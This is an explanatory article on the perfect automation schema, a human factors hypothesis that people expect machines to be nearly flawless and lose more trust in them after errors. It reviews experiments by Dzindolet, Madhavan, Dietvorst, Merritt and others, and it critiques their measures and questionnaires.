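# The perfect automation schema: expecting machines never to err

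## What the perfect automation schema says and where it came from

The perfect automation schema is a hypothesis in human factors psychology, the study of how people work with machines and equipment. It concerns what people expect of automation (technology that gathers information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person) and how they react when it makes a mistake. The psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues proposed it around 2002, after experiments in which students rated a machine's abilities highly and then chose not to use it.

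The hypothesis contains three claims:

- People expect machines to perform almost perfectly.
- Because of that expectation, a visible error costs a machine more trust than the same error would cost a person.
- People differ in how strongly they hold the expectation, and those who hold it most strongly lose the most trust when a machine errs.

Any one of these could hold without the others. Someone might expect a great deal of machines and still forgive them easily, for instance.

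*Pure PCM of the Tesla Crash*, a paper that applies the idea of a schema to a 2016 accident with a partly automated car, traces the term to early twentieth-century psychology, and in particular to Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 described schemas as active organisations of past reactions and experiences. A schema is a stored set of expectations about a kind of thing, and it guides what a person notices and remembers. A diner with a schema for restaurants expects a menu and a bill, so the diner will remember little about a waiter who brings both, but would remember a waiter who sat down and started eating. By the same reasoning, a user who expects a machine to be right overlooks its correct answers and notices its errors.

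Schemas can also lead people to drop or alter details that do not fit what they already know, as English readers tended to do when Bartlett asked them to retell a Native American folk tale. So schema theory alone does not settle whether people will remember a machine's errors, as the hypothesis requires, or explain them away.

### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following or using the aid (the machine or person that supplies the help). An operator who believes an automatic controller will keep a boiler steady trusts it, and relies on it by switching it on. Trust and reliance usually go together, but an operator may trust a controller fully and have no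 time to switch it on. In experiments, a questionnaire about trust and a count of how often people follow advice can therefore give different results.

Misuse and disuse are terms from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance, using automation when one would do better without it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Both terms depend on how well the machine performs compared with the person, so refusing help from a machine that performs worse is sensible rather than disuse.

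According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a hazard arises in one hour out of a thousand, and a detector catches every case but also gives a false alarm in one hour out of a hundred. Users will hear about ten false alarms for each real one. They can learn to ignore such an alarm from experience alone, without any special beliefs about machines. The perfect automation schema is meant to explain a more puzzling kind of disuse, in which people reject a machine even though their experience gives them good reason to use it.

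### What happens to trust after a failure

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Bonnie Muir developed a theory of trust in machines from research on trust between people. She proposed that operators trust automation when it is predictable and dependable and they have faith that it will cope with new situations. She predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly while the system ran without error.

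John Lee and Neville Moray tested some of this with a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) summarises the design. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could easily switch at any time. One subsystem failed periodically. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. Some tended to prefer manual control and others automation, and once they had chosen one for a subsystem, they rarely switched during that session, even after a failure.

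Trust itself did change, though that summary of behaviour seems to count against Muir. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis reporting four experiments with the plant, found that a fault affected trust over several trials. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing preference accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variance in the use of the automatic controllers. Reliance therefore followed trust, but with inertia and only in combination with self-confidence. The design may have added to the inertia. The faulty subsystem failed under both manual and automatic control, so a failure gave operators little reason to think they would do better by hand.

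In 1996 Muir and Moray published results closer to the original prediction. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust significantly, even if it didn't affect the system's overall performance, and operators switched to manual control when they distrusted the automation. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also found that failures shift trust more than successes do, and that a failure lowers trust more when the final outcome is bad.

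So the lopsidedness Muir predicted seems real, but it isn't specific to machines, since she took it from research on people. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both conditions, and when its performance declined, trust dropped quickly in both. A theory that errors reduce trust in machines more than trust in people has to add some difference between the two, and Dzindolet's group added the expectation people bring with them.

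### The 2001 framework

*A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the pasteurisation finding that how good operators thought the machine was compared with themselves predicted their use of automation. Dzindolet and colleagues turned this into a sequence of judgements.

The user first estimates how reliable the aid is. This estimate depends on the aid's actual reliability and on a prior expectation that a machine will outperform a person, which the report calls the bias toward automation. In the group's soldier-detection experiments, students who had not yet worked with an aid predicted that a machine would perform almost perfectly and a human much worse. Evidence for this bias was already mixed. The report cites a 1973 study in which people initially had negative expectations of automation, and Lee and See describe work by Victor Riley in which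 students distrusted automation and used it less than pilots did.

Users also estimate their own reliability, and self-serving bias distorts this estimate. People overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time and exaggerate their part in good outcomes, so the researchers expected users to overrate their manual performance too.

The user then compares the two estimates. The result is the aid's *perceived utility*, which is high if the aid seems better than the user. The user relies on the aid when perceived utility is high and works manually when it is low. Overestimating it can lead to misuse, and underestimating it can lead to disuse.

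Improving a machine may therefore not make people rely on it more. Suppose a user is right 75% of the time by hand but believes she is right 85% of the time. If she thinks the aid is right 80% of the time, she will ignore it, and she will still ignore it if an engineer's improvements raise her estimate to 84%, because that is below the 85% she credits herself with. Dzindolet and colleagues used this threshold to explain a conflict in the literature. Riley had found that people over-relied more on a more reliable system, whereas Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found over-reliance both on a monitoring system that was consistently right 87.5% of the time and on one that was right 56.25% of the time. The explanation is a little too convenient, because the framework can fit either result unless someone measures what users believed about the aid and about themselves.

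In the framework, effort and responsibility also affect how much people rely on an aid. They rely on it more when they are tired, bored or busy with other tasks, when the result matters little, or when a capable aid makes them feel dispensable.

### Automation bias and the bias toward automation

The report uses two similar terms and distinguishes them in a footnote. *Automation bias* comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 defined it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It is a shortcut in which a person stops looking for an answer because the machine has supplied one. The *bias toward automation* is a belief about how good machines are compared with people. The footnote adds that the shortcut does not strictly require a machine, because people might rely on a human adviser's answer in the same way.

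Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite other evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment on both errors with 80 students. The students used a joystick to track a moving target on a simplified flight display while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the monitor could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

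The monitor stayed silent on six of the hundred events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the monitor gave a wrong instruction, which students followed an average of 3.92 times, although the correct reading was on the screen in front of them. The monitor still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. Using the monitor was therefore not itself misuse, but students misused it at particular moments.

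Asked afterwards, these students put the monitor's reliability at 81 to 82%, when it was really 94% both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions. They apparently didn't think it was nearly perfect, though they may have expected more before they had the chance to see it fail. An expectation of perfection is a poor explanation for errors that people make while holding such a modest opinion of the machine. Responsibility is a better explanation, since students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

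### From one expectation to misuse and then disuse

High expectations could still produce misuse on their own, and the schema is attractive because the same expectations could produce disuse later. If an aid is right 90% of the time and a user expects 99%, she sees little point in checking its answers and misses some errors she would otherwise have caught. This misuse can sustain itself for a while, because Muir and Moray found that operators monitor automation less the more they trust it, and the errors she misses don't lower her opinion of the aid.

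Then she notices an error. It contradicts her expectations, so she remembers it, and her estimate of the aid's accuracy drops to, say, 80%. She believes she is right 88% of the time herself, so the aid's perceived utility is now low. She goes back to working by hand, although the aid is as good as it was the day before and better than she is. This is disuse, and it may sustain itself. An operator who has switched off an automatic controller can no longer watch it perform, which Lee and See suggest may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover when reliability improves.

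A high expectation of an aid does not by itself imply that a user's estimate of its reliability will collapse after one error. If she expects it to be right 98% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it make two mistakes in a hundred attempts, one more mistake should lower her estimate only to about 97%. A collapse requires a different sort of belief. A second user might think there is a 95% chance that the aid is flawless and a 5% chance that it is defective and right only 60% of the time. Her overall expectation is also 98%, but because a flawless aid cannot err, she can conclude from a single mistake that hers is defective, and her estimate falls to 60%. The two users start with the same expectation but react quite differently to an error, which may be why later researchers began measuring all-or-none thinking about automation separately from high expectations.

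The 2001 report describes the expectation of near-perfect performance but doesn't use the word "schema". The name seems to have first appeared in print the following year, in a *Human Factors* article by Dzindolet, Linda Pierce, Hall Beck and Lloyd Dawe. Their participants said they favoured machine aids over human ones, yet were more likely to disuse the machines. The researchers explained this mismatch by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, which they had not measured. Nobody had a way to measure it until *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* supplied a questionnaire more than a decade later.

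## The soldier-detection experiments, 1999 to 2003

The results that led Dzindolet's group to assume a "perfect automation" schema came from one simple task, described in their 2001 report. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided whether each one contained a soldier. About half of the roughly 200 slides showed one soldier in some degree of camouflage, and the rest showed only terrain. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second, so some soldiers were obvious and others were easy to miss. Students took as long as they liked to answer and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The experimenters told them that missing a soldier was as serious as reporting one who wasn't there.

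The aid was a "contrast detector". Students learned that a computer routine rapidly scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. It then displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

### What students expected from the detector

In one experiment, the researchers told half the students that they would see the detector's decisions, and the other half that they would see the previous participant's. They told both groups that the aid was not perfect. Before starting, students predicted that the machine would make an average of 14.19 errors in 200 slides (about 93% accuracy). They predicted 46.17 errors from the person (about 77% accuracy). Guessing would produce about 100 errors.

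This large gap is direct evidence that these students expected more of the machine, but they didn't quite expect perfection. A student who expected 14 errors would expect one about every 14 slides, and shouldn't be shocked when it came. The human aid was another student, so the result doesn't show whether people would rate a machine above a trained observer.

The two predictions suggest how the same record could disappoint people when it comes from a machine and impress them when it comes from a person. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes 20 errors in 200 slides, about six more than students expected of the detector and 26 fewer than they expected of a fellow student. At 75% accuracy, it makes 50 errors, which is 36 more than they expected of the detector but only four more than they expected of the student. If people judge an aid against what they expected, they will rate a machine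 lower than a person who gives the same answers.

### Advice before the decision

The group used two procedures, which differed in when students saw the aid's decision. In the 2001 article *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, students saw it before they answered. The experiment had 91 students and 226 slides. Some students worked without an aid, and the others had a detector that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

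The researchers defined misuse as the students' error rate on slides where the detector was wrong, and disuse as their error rate on slides where it was right. Misuse was .27 and disuse was .13, a statistically significant difference (F(1, 65) = 31.43, p < .01). Misuse exceeded disuse regardless of the detector's reliability, and students didn't rely more on the more reliable detectors.

The researchers calculated these rates using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say "yes", so the rates are not simple proportions of wrong answers. A rate of .27 means roughly that, given one slide with a soldier and one without, there is a 27% chance that the student's answers and confidence ratings would rank the slide without a soldier as more likely to have one.

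Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the result to automation bias, the habit of using a machine's output as a shortcut. They also suggested that reliability made no difference because students received information about it early in the session, and that feedback after every slide might have had more effect.

The measure of misuse is seriously flawed. Anyone who gives the detector's advice any weight will tend to do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, so even sensible users will show more "misuse" than "disuse". Suppose a student is right 80% of the time on her own and her detector is right 90% of the time. If she ignores it, and the two make their mistakes independently, she errs on 20% of the slides whether the detector is right or wrong. If she copies it every time, she errs on every slide where it is wrong and on none of the others. This gives her a misuse score of 1.0,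 the worst possible, even though she has halved her errors from 20% to 10%. She hasn't misused the detector in the ordinary sense, which is relying on automation when one would do better without it.

The real students would probably have made fewer errors, too, if they had copied the best detector. Suppose .27 and .13 were ordinary error rates and held at every level of reliability. Students with the 90% detector would then have erred on about 14% of slides (0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.13), compared with 10% if they had copied it. Students with the 60% detector would have erred on about 19%, compared with 40% if they had copied it. The more telling result is therefore that reliability made so little difference. Students seem to have treated a good detector and a poor one much alike, which is a mistake with at least one of them.

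### Advice after the decision

In the other procedure, which the group used in experiments from 1999, students answered and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's decision. This kept them from using the detector as a shortcut. After all 200 slides, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The experimenters then offered $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Each student had to choose whether the coupons would depend on their own decisions or the detector's.

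Most students chose their own decisions over the detector's, including 81% of those who had learned that the detector performed far better than they had. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, also from 1999, 67% of students ignored the aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

Refusing the more accurate aid cost students little money. A student who is right 80% of the time averages eight correct answers in ten trials, worth $4.00, while a detector that is right 90% of the time averages nine, worth $4.50. Using her own answers therefore costs her 50 cents on average, and if her errors and the detector's are independent, she has about a 38% chance of earning at least as much as she would have with the detector. A mild preference for her own work would be enough to make her refuse the aid.

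The researchers didn't vary the stakes in these experiments, but they predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse. That seems to conflict with their own framework, in which people rely less on an aid when the outcome matters. In the same report, they suggest that disuse may be the bigger problem in combat, and mention Gulf War soldiers who said in interviews that they had turned off their automated systems.

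### The reasons students gave

Students also had to justify their choice in writing, and distrust was only one of the reasons they gave. In one experiment, 23% of participants wrote that they did not rely on the detector because they trusted it less than themselves.

Other students had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did, and 71% of them explained that they wouldn't earn more by switching to its answers. They were correct, so their choice to rely on their own answers wasn't disuse. But the same reasoning gave them no cause to prefer their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that they did so because relying on oneself provides an illusion of control.

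Some students felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". Twenty-four students with a human aid (44%) gave this reason, compared with nine with a machine (17%). Perhaps students felt worse about collecting coupons for another student's work than for a computer's.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three kinds of error that help sort these reasons. An operator makes a recognition error by not realising that there is a choice between automation and manual control, an appraisal error by misjudging how good either option is, and an action error by knowingly picking the worse one. A collapse of trust would produce an appraisal error. A student who believes the feedback but wants to earn her own coupons makes an action error,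 at least if only coupons count.

The 81% of students who chose to rely on themselves had received the information they needed to correct a mistaken appraisal. Some may have disbelieved it or expected the next ten trials to go better, but others may have accepted it and still made the same choice. We can't tell these students apart from their choice alone, so a high rate of disuse does not establish that trust collapsed.

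### Did the timing of the advice matter?

Dzindolet and colleagues concluded from the two procedures that students misused the detector when its advice came first and disused it when the advice came afterwards. They called this "indirect evidence" of automation bias because they were comparing results from separate studies.

The studies also measured different things. One tracked errors on each slide, while the other recorded a single choice about payment, which some students made after being told the total scores. A student choosing between her own answers and those of a better detector can rely on the detector appropriately or disuse it, but she cannot misuse it. The contrast between misuse in one procedure and disuse in the other is therefore partly due to what each study measured.

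*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, a more recent paper, compared the two timings in a single experiment. Participants tried to detect deepfakes (realistic fake media made with AI) and received an AI's advice either along with the decision or after an initial evaluation. The advice improved their performance, but its timing made no difference. Their willingness to agree with the AI depended on how much they trusted it, given what they expected of its ability. The experiment didn't include a choice like the one about coupons, so it doesn't contradict the 81% result, but it makes timing a less likely explanation for the difference between the two procedures.

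### Why a machine's errors might stand out

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, reported three experiments with nearly 275 students in all. The students were biased towards relying on themselves. The article introduced the perfect automation schema to explain why they underused machine aids more than human ones despite rating the machines higher.

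The proposed mechanism depends on which errors a user can notice. When a soldier is in plain view and the detector displays "absent", the student knows it is wrong. When it displays "present" on a slide where she saw nothing, she can't tell whether she missed a soldier or the detector gave a false alarm.

Suppose half of the 200 slides are easy and half are hard. The student is right on all the easy slides and 60 of the hard ones, or 80% overall. The detector is right on 90 slides of each kind. On the easy slides, she sees the detector make ten obvious mistakes and makes none herself. On the hard slides, if their errors are independent, they disagree 42 times and the detector is right in 36 of those cases, but she doesn't learn this unless someone gives her feedback after each slide. Without that feedback, she can confirm ten of the detector's mistakes and none of her own, although she made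 40 and the detector made 20.

A student who sees her aid make ten mistakes has good reason to prefer her own answers, whether the aid is a machine or a person. The perfect automation schema is needed only to explain why missing an obvious soldier would lower her opinion of a machine more than her opinion of a fellow student, from whom she expects less.

The fairness reasons give this account some indirect support. If students felt more obliged to rely on themselves when the aid was human, they should have disused human aids more. But they disused machines more, so whatever turned them against machines would have had to outweigh that obligation.

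However, students could have rejected the machine because its errors seemed unpredictable, even if they had expected many of them. Liang and colleagues (2022) point out that people can imagine another person's perspective, while the steps by which an algorithm reaches its recommendation may be opaque or unfamiliar. A student can imagine why someone else missed a soldier after a glimpse of less than a second, and guess when it will happen again, but she may have no idea which slides a contrast detector will get wrong.

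### Explanations and feedback

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, examined trust itself in three further studies with Cameron University students and the Fort Sill slides. Students initially considered the detector trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable detectors unless they were told why errors might occur. This explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

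Of the group's experiments, these come closest to showing the loss of trust that the schema predicts. The earlier choice about coupons reflected fairness and the wish for control as well as trust. Here the researchers could connect what students thought of the detector with how they used it. They were cautious about their instruments and called for valid and reliable self-report measures of trust in automation. The studies concern an automated aid, so the fall in trust doesn't by itself show that students would have lost less trust in a person who made the same errors.

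The effect of explanations fits the idea that people treat a machine as either flawless or broken. An explanation shows them that the detector can work as designed and still have a particular weakness. A student who knows that the detector searches for contrasts can see how it might miss a soldier whose uniform blends into a bush, and needn't conclude that its other answers are worthless.

The effect also fits the simpler idea that people avoid machines whose errors they can't understand. Under either interpretation, the explanation is flawed because it gives a reason for errors but no indication of how many to expect. The remark about contrasts applies equally well to a detector that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time, so it can make either one's errors seem excusable.

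Dzindolet and colleagues summarise an experiment from 2000 in which disuse fell when students learned of the detector's superior performance after each trial, at the end of the 200 trials, or both. Liang and colleagues likewise found that people relied more on an algorithm when they had more opportunities to learn about it.

Feedback can reduce self-reliance and still leave most people relying on themselves, as 81% of the students did after seeing the final totals. Feedback after each slide has an advantage over a total because it reveals successes of the detector that users otherwise can't recognise. The student in the example above would discover the 36 hard slides on which the detector was right and she was wrong. With a poor detector, the same feedback would show her the mistakes on hard slides that she couldn't otherwise notice.

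## Comparing machines with people and measuring the schema, 2006 to 2023

Dzindolet's group had suggested that a machine loses trust mainly through mistakes its user can see. In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this by controlling which trials an automated aid failed on as participants used it to search for targets. In the first of two studies, one group's aid missed targets only on easy trials, and another group's only on difficult ones. The second study also varied the type of error. One group's aid erred only on difficult trials, while two other groups' aids also erred on easy trials, either by missing targets or by giving false alarms.

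In both studies, participants whose aid had made easy mistakes trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The first study shows most clearly why this reaction was harmful. An aid that missed targets only on easy trials was dependable on the difficult ones, where people most need help, yet participants overruled it there. They may have reasoned that a machine that missed obvious targets would also miss hidden ones. That would be a fair inference about a person, since people usually find the same targets hard, but different targets may be hard for a machine.

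Neither study included a human aid, however. People might write off a colleague just as quickly for missing something in plain sight.

### The same advice from a person and from a machine

Madhavan and Wiegmann's review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007), offers a reason why people might react differently to errors by machines and by other people. People expect a machine to perform consistently, so they take an error as a sign that something is wrong with it. They forgive the same error more readily in a person, because they expect people to make occasional mistakes.

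Alarcon's 2021 report for the US Air Force, *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, contrasts Madhavan and Wiegmann's review with a rival view, the "computers as social actors" approach of Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon. Nass and Moon found that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers, even while saying that computers have no feelings. If this habit extends to errors, people should treat a machine's mistake much like a person's. Alarcon also points out that the evidence behind Madhavan and Wiegmann's account mostly concerns how well people think machines perform, and largely leaves out what they think machines are for and how they think machines work.

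Madhavan compared human and automated advisers in her 2005 dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, and published two studies on the question with Wiegmann in 2007. In the first, participants read descriptions of human and automated advisers, each presented as a novice or an expert, and rated them before receiving any advice. In the second, participants screened airline luggage with the help of such advisers, whose advice was correct 90% or 70% of the time.

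Before they used the advisers, participants thought the machines were more reliable than the people, whether novice or expert. But they trusted the expert person more than the expert machine, and trusted the machine more only when both were novices. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues later found a similar ordering with AI in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*.

In the luggage task, participants accepted more advice from novice machines than from novice people. But when expert advisers were right only 70% of the time, participants followed the machine less than the person, even though they still said they trusted the machines more.

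This is better evidence than the soldier-detection experiments that expectations matter, because a label changed what participants expected while the quality of the advice stayed the same. If people were simply harsher on machines, they should have been harsher on the novice machine too. But the effect appeared only with experts that made many errors, and in what participants did rather than in the trust they reported, although the hypothesis is about trust.

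The earlier pump experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan may help explain the mismatch. *The dynamics of trust* reports that trust guided how participants allocated tasks to both automation and human partners, but less strongly with human partners. The same loss of trust could therefore lead someone to abandon a machine but keep working with a person. Social obligation is one possible reason, since overruling a colleague is more awkward than switching off a controller.

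People don't always start out trusting machines more. In *Who's the real expert here?*, participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with insurgents and improvised bombs, with advice from human and automated advisers whose credentials varied. They trusted the human adviser more unless the machine's credentials were far better. Their trust also predicted their reliance well, unlike in the luggage task. Choosing a convoy route means guessing what insurgents will do, and participants may have thought people were better at that than at spotting a weapon in an X-ray image.

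### Algorithm aversion

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a better algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. The task in some experiments was to predict MBA students' performance from their applications, and in the others it was to rank US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks.

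Participants first saw how the model's forecasts compared with the real outcomes, how a human's did, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a human's. The human was the participant in most of the experiments and someone else in one.

Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster when both make the same mistake.

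These experiments support the claim that people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after seeing it make an error. They also avoid a problem with the cafeteria coupon study, where students might have refused to stake coupons on the detector simply because they preferred to be paid for their own work. Dietvorst's participants could have had the same preference, but it would not explain why those who had never seen the model perform were much more willing to choose it than those who had, since it would have affected both groups.

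Part of the result can still be explained without assuming bias. People already know that they forecast badly, so seeing a few more of their own errors teaches them little, while the model's errors give them new information. The experiment with somebody else's forecasts weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because participants also know roughly how well other people forecast.

The experiments don't test whether people expect machines to be nearly perfect. A participant only had to think the model would beat the human to choose it, even if they expected both to forecast badly. The experiments also don't test whether the people with the strongest expectations lose the most trust, which would require measuring each person's expectations.

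### A questionnaire for the schema

Stephanie Merritt and her colleagues supplied that measure in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, which divides the schema into two parts. *High expectations* is the belief that automation performs very well, and one of its items is "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." *All-or-none thinking* is the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all, and one of its items is "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." Respondents rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 5.

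In two studies, participants completed the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. The two parts of the schema, high expectations and all-or-none thinking, barely correlated in one sample (.05) and correlated modestly in the other (.38). Only all-or-none thinking predicted how far trust fell after the aid made errors. Merritt and colleagues suggested that it alone might be the better measure of the schema.

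Dzindolet's group had attributed the loss of trust to people's expectations of machines. Here, how high those expectations were didn't predict how much trust people lost, which substantially revises the earlier explanation.

Later papers sometimes overstate the earlier evidence. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, credit Dzindolet's group with observing that users with a stronger schema lost more trust after errors. But the experiments of 2002 and 2003 showed only how students in general reacted to a detector. They didn't measure the schema in individuals, so the claim about differences between people was still a hypothesis.

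### How the same expectation can produce different reactions

The earlier example of two users who both expected 98% accuracy suggests why all-or-none thinking might matter more than high expectations. The user who thought her aid was either flawless or defective lost far more faith in it after a single mistake than the other user did. In a more realistic example, also with invented numbers, even a sound aid errs occasionally. Both users expect 96.6% accuracy and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

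The first user has a graded belief, which we can write as Beta(28, 1), a probability distribution over the aid's possible levels of reliability. Its mean is 28/29, or 96.6%. Each correct answer adds one to the first number and each error adds one to the second, so a single error gives Beta(28, 2) and lowers her estimate to 28/30, or 93.3%.

The second user thinks the aid is either sound, and right 99% of the time, or broken, and right 50% of the time. She thinks there is a 95% chance that it is sound and a 5% chance that it is broken. Overall, she also expects it to be right 96.6% of the time (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50).

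Then the aid makes an error. A sound aid would do this 1% of the time and a broken one 50% of the time, so the probability that hers is broken rises to

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72.

Her estimate of its reliability is now 0.28 × 0.99 + 0.72 × 0.50, or about 63%, a fall of 33 percentage points instead of three.

Her strong reaction is right if machines of this kind tend to either work properly or be broken, as a sensor with a loose wire might be. It is a problem only if her belief about the machine, rather than her reasoning, is wrong, for example if the aid is a detector that is consistently right about 90% of the time.

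The calculation also shows what a reasonable collapse should look like afterwards. Suppose both users keep watching the aid and it makes no more errors:

| | Graded belief | Sound-or-broken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| After the error | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| After five more correct answers | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| After ten more correct answers | 95.0% | 98.9% |

The second user soon trusts the aid more than the first does, because a broken aid would be unlikely to give ten correct answers in a row. If people's trust falls sharply and stays low through a long run of correct answers, this kind of belief can't be the whole explanation. People may have stopped watching the aid, or they may think an aid that has failed once is likely to fail again, however well it performs in the meantime.

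The order of a fixed set of answers does not affect either user's final estimate. If the ten correct answers come first, the second user is almost certain that the aid is sound before the error occurs, and her estimate afterwards is still 98.9%. An early error should therefore sharply lower an all-or-none thinker's estimate, while a late one should barely change it, unless she thinks a sound aid can break down partway through. An experimenter could test this by moving the same error from the start of a session to the end.

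### The level of trust and the fall in trust

In 2019 Lyons and Guznov reported results that seem to reverse those of 2015. Two of their three studies used a simulator in which people worked with robots. The third was a survey of F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of the aircraft when it is about to fly into the ground. In all three, people with high expectations of automation reported more trust, while all-or-none thinking was unrelated to trust.

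Lyons and Guznov's result is about how much people trust a machine, while the 2015 result is about how much trust they lose when it errs. Suppose people with high expectations start at 6 on a seven-point trust scale, everyone else starts at 5, and an error lowers everyone's trust by one point. High expectations then go with more trust both before and after the error, but don't predict the size of the fall. Now suppose all-or-none thinkers and others all start at 5.5, and an error lowers the first group to 3.5 and the second to 5. All-or-none thinking is then unrelated to trust before the error, but predicts a larger fall after it.

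Both results can be true, depending on how many machine failures the people in Lyons and Guznov's studies had seen. If all-or-none thinkers lose more trust after errors, and didn't start with more of it, they should report less trust than others once they have seen a machine fail. Finding no link is therefore unsurprising among people who had seen few failures, but would be harder to reconcile with the 2015 findings among people who had seen many.

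Merritt and colleagues found a similar division in an online survey of 475 people. High expectations correlated with a general tendency to trust machines (.35), but all-or-none thinking did not (-.04). The survey also asked how often people would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they were very busy. People with higher expectations said they would monitor it less (-.25), while all-or-none thinking was not significantly related to monitoring.

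These answers were about imagined situations, and people may behave differently in a real car. Still, they suggest that the original account, in which one expectation leads first to misuse and then to disuse, may combine two separate tendencies. People with high expectations check a machine too little, and all-or-none thinkers, who may be different people, give up on it too quickly.

In another luggage-screening experiment, 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images for weapons with aids of differing reliability. Those who most expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in reliability. This result is closer to the original hypothesis that the expectation itself makes people react strongly. But the experiment measured expectation differently from Merritt, and sensitivity to a real change in reliability can be good judgement.

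### How well do the questionnaires work?

All these comparisons depend on a questionnaire with known faults. In the 2019 survey, Merritt and colleagues dropped the reverse-worded items because they worked badly, as they had in 2015. The remaining items still didn't fit the two-part model well. Internal consistency, which measures how closely answers to a scale's items agree, was .69 for high expectations and .64 for all-or-none thinking, and Merritt and colleagues judged both inadequate.

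The two parts were also more closely correlated than before, at an estimated .60 compared with .05 and .38 in the earlier samples. This weakens but doesn't refute the argument that they are separate beliefs. If they were one belief, they should have had similar relationships with trust and monitoring, but those relationships differed.

Respondents averaged 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for all-or-none thinking, both slightly below the midpoint of 3, so the typical respondent leaned towards rejecting the schema. This needn't contradict the Oklahoma students' prediction that a detector would be right about 93% of the time, since somebody who expects 93% accuracy should disagree that automated systems can "always" be counted on. But the averages suggest that few people literally expect perfection, and that the schema is better thought of as a matter of degree.

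Gibson, Capiola and colleagues tried to solve the measurement problem with an updated questionnaire, published in 2023. They wrote new items for both parts of the schema, explored how the items grouped in one study and checked the grouping in a second. The new scale was acceptably reliable, but it was only about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use.

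Random noise in a scale weakens its correlations, but only by the square root of its reliability, so a cleaner scale can't make a weak relationship strong. If a scale with a reliability of .64 correlates at .30 with trust, raising its reliability to .85 should increase the correlation only to about .35, a difference a single study could easily miss. A cleaner scale is still useful, especially for judging individuals.

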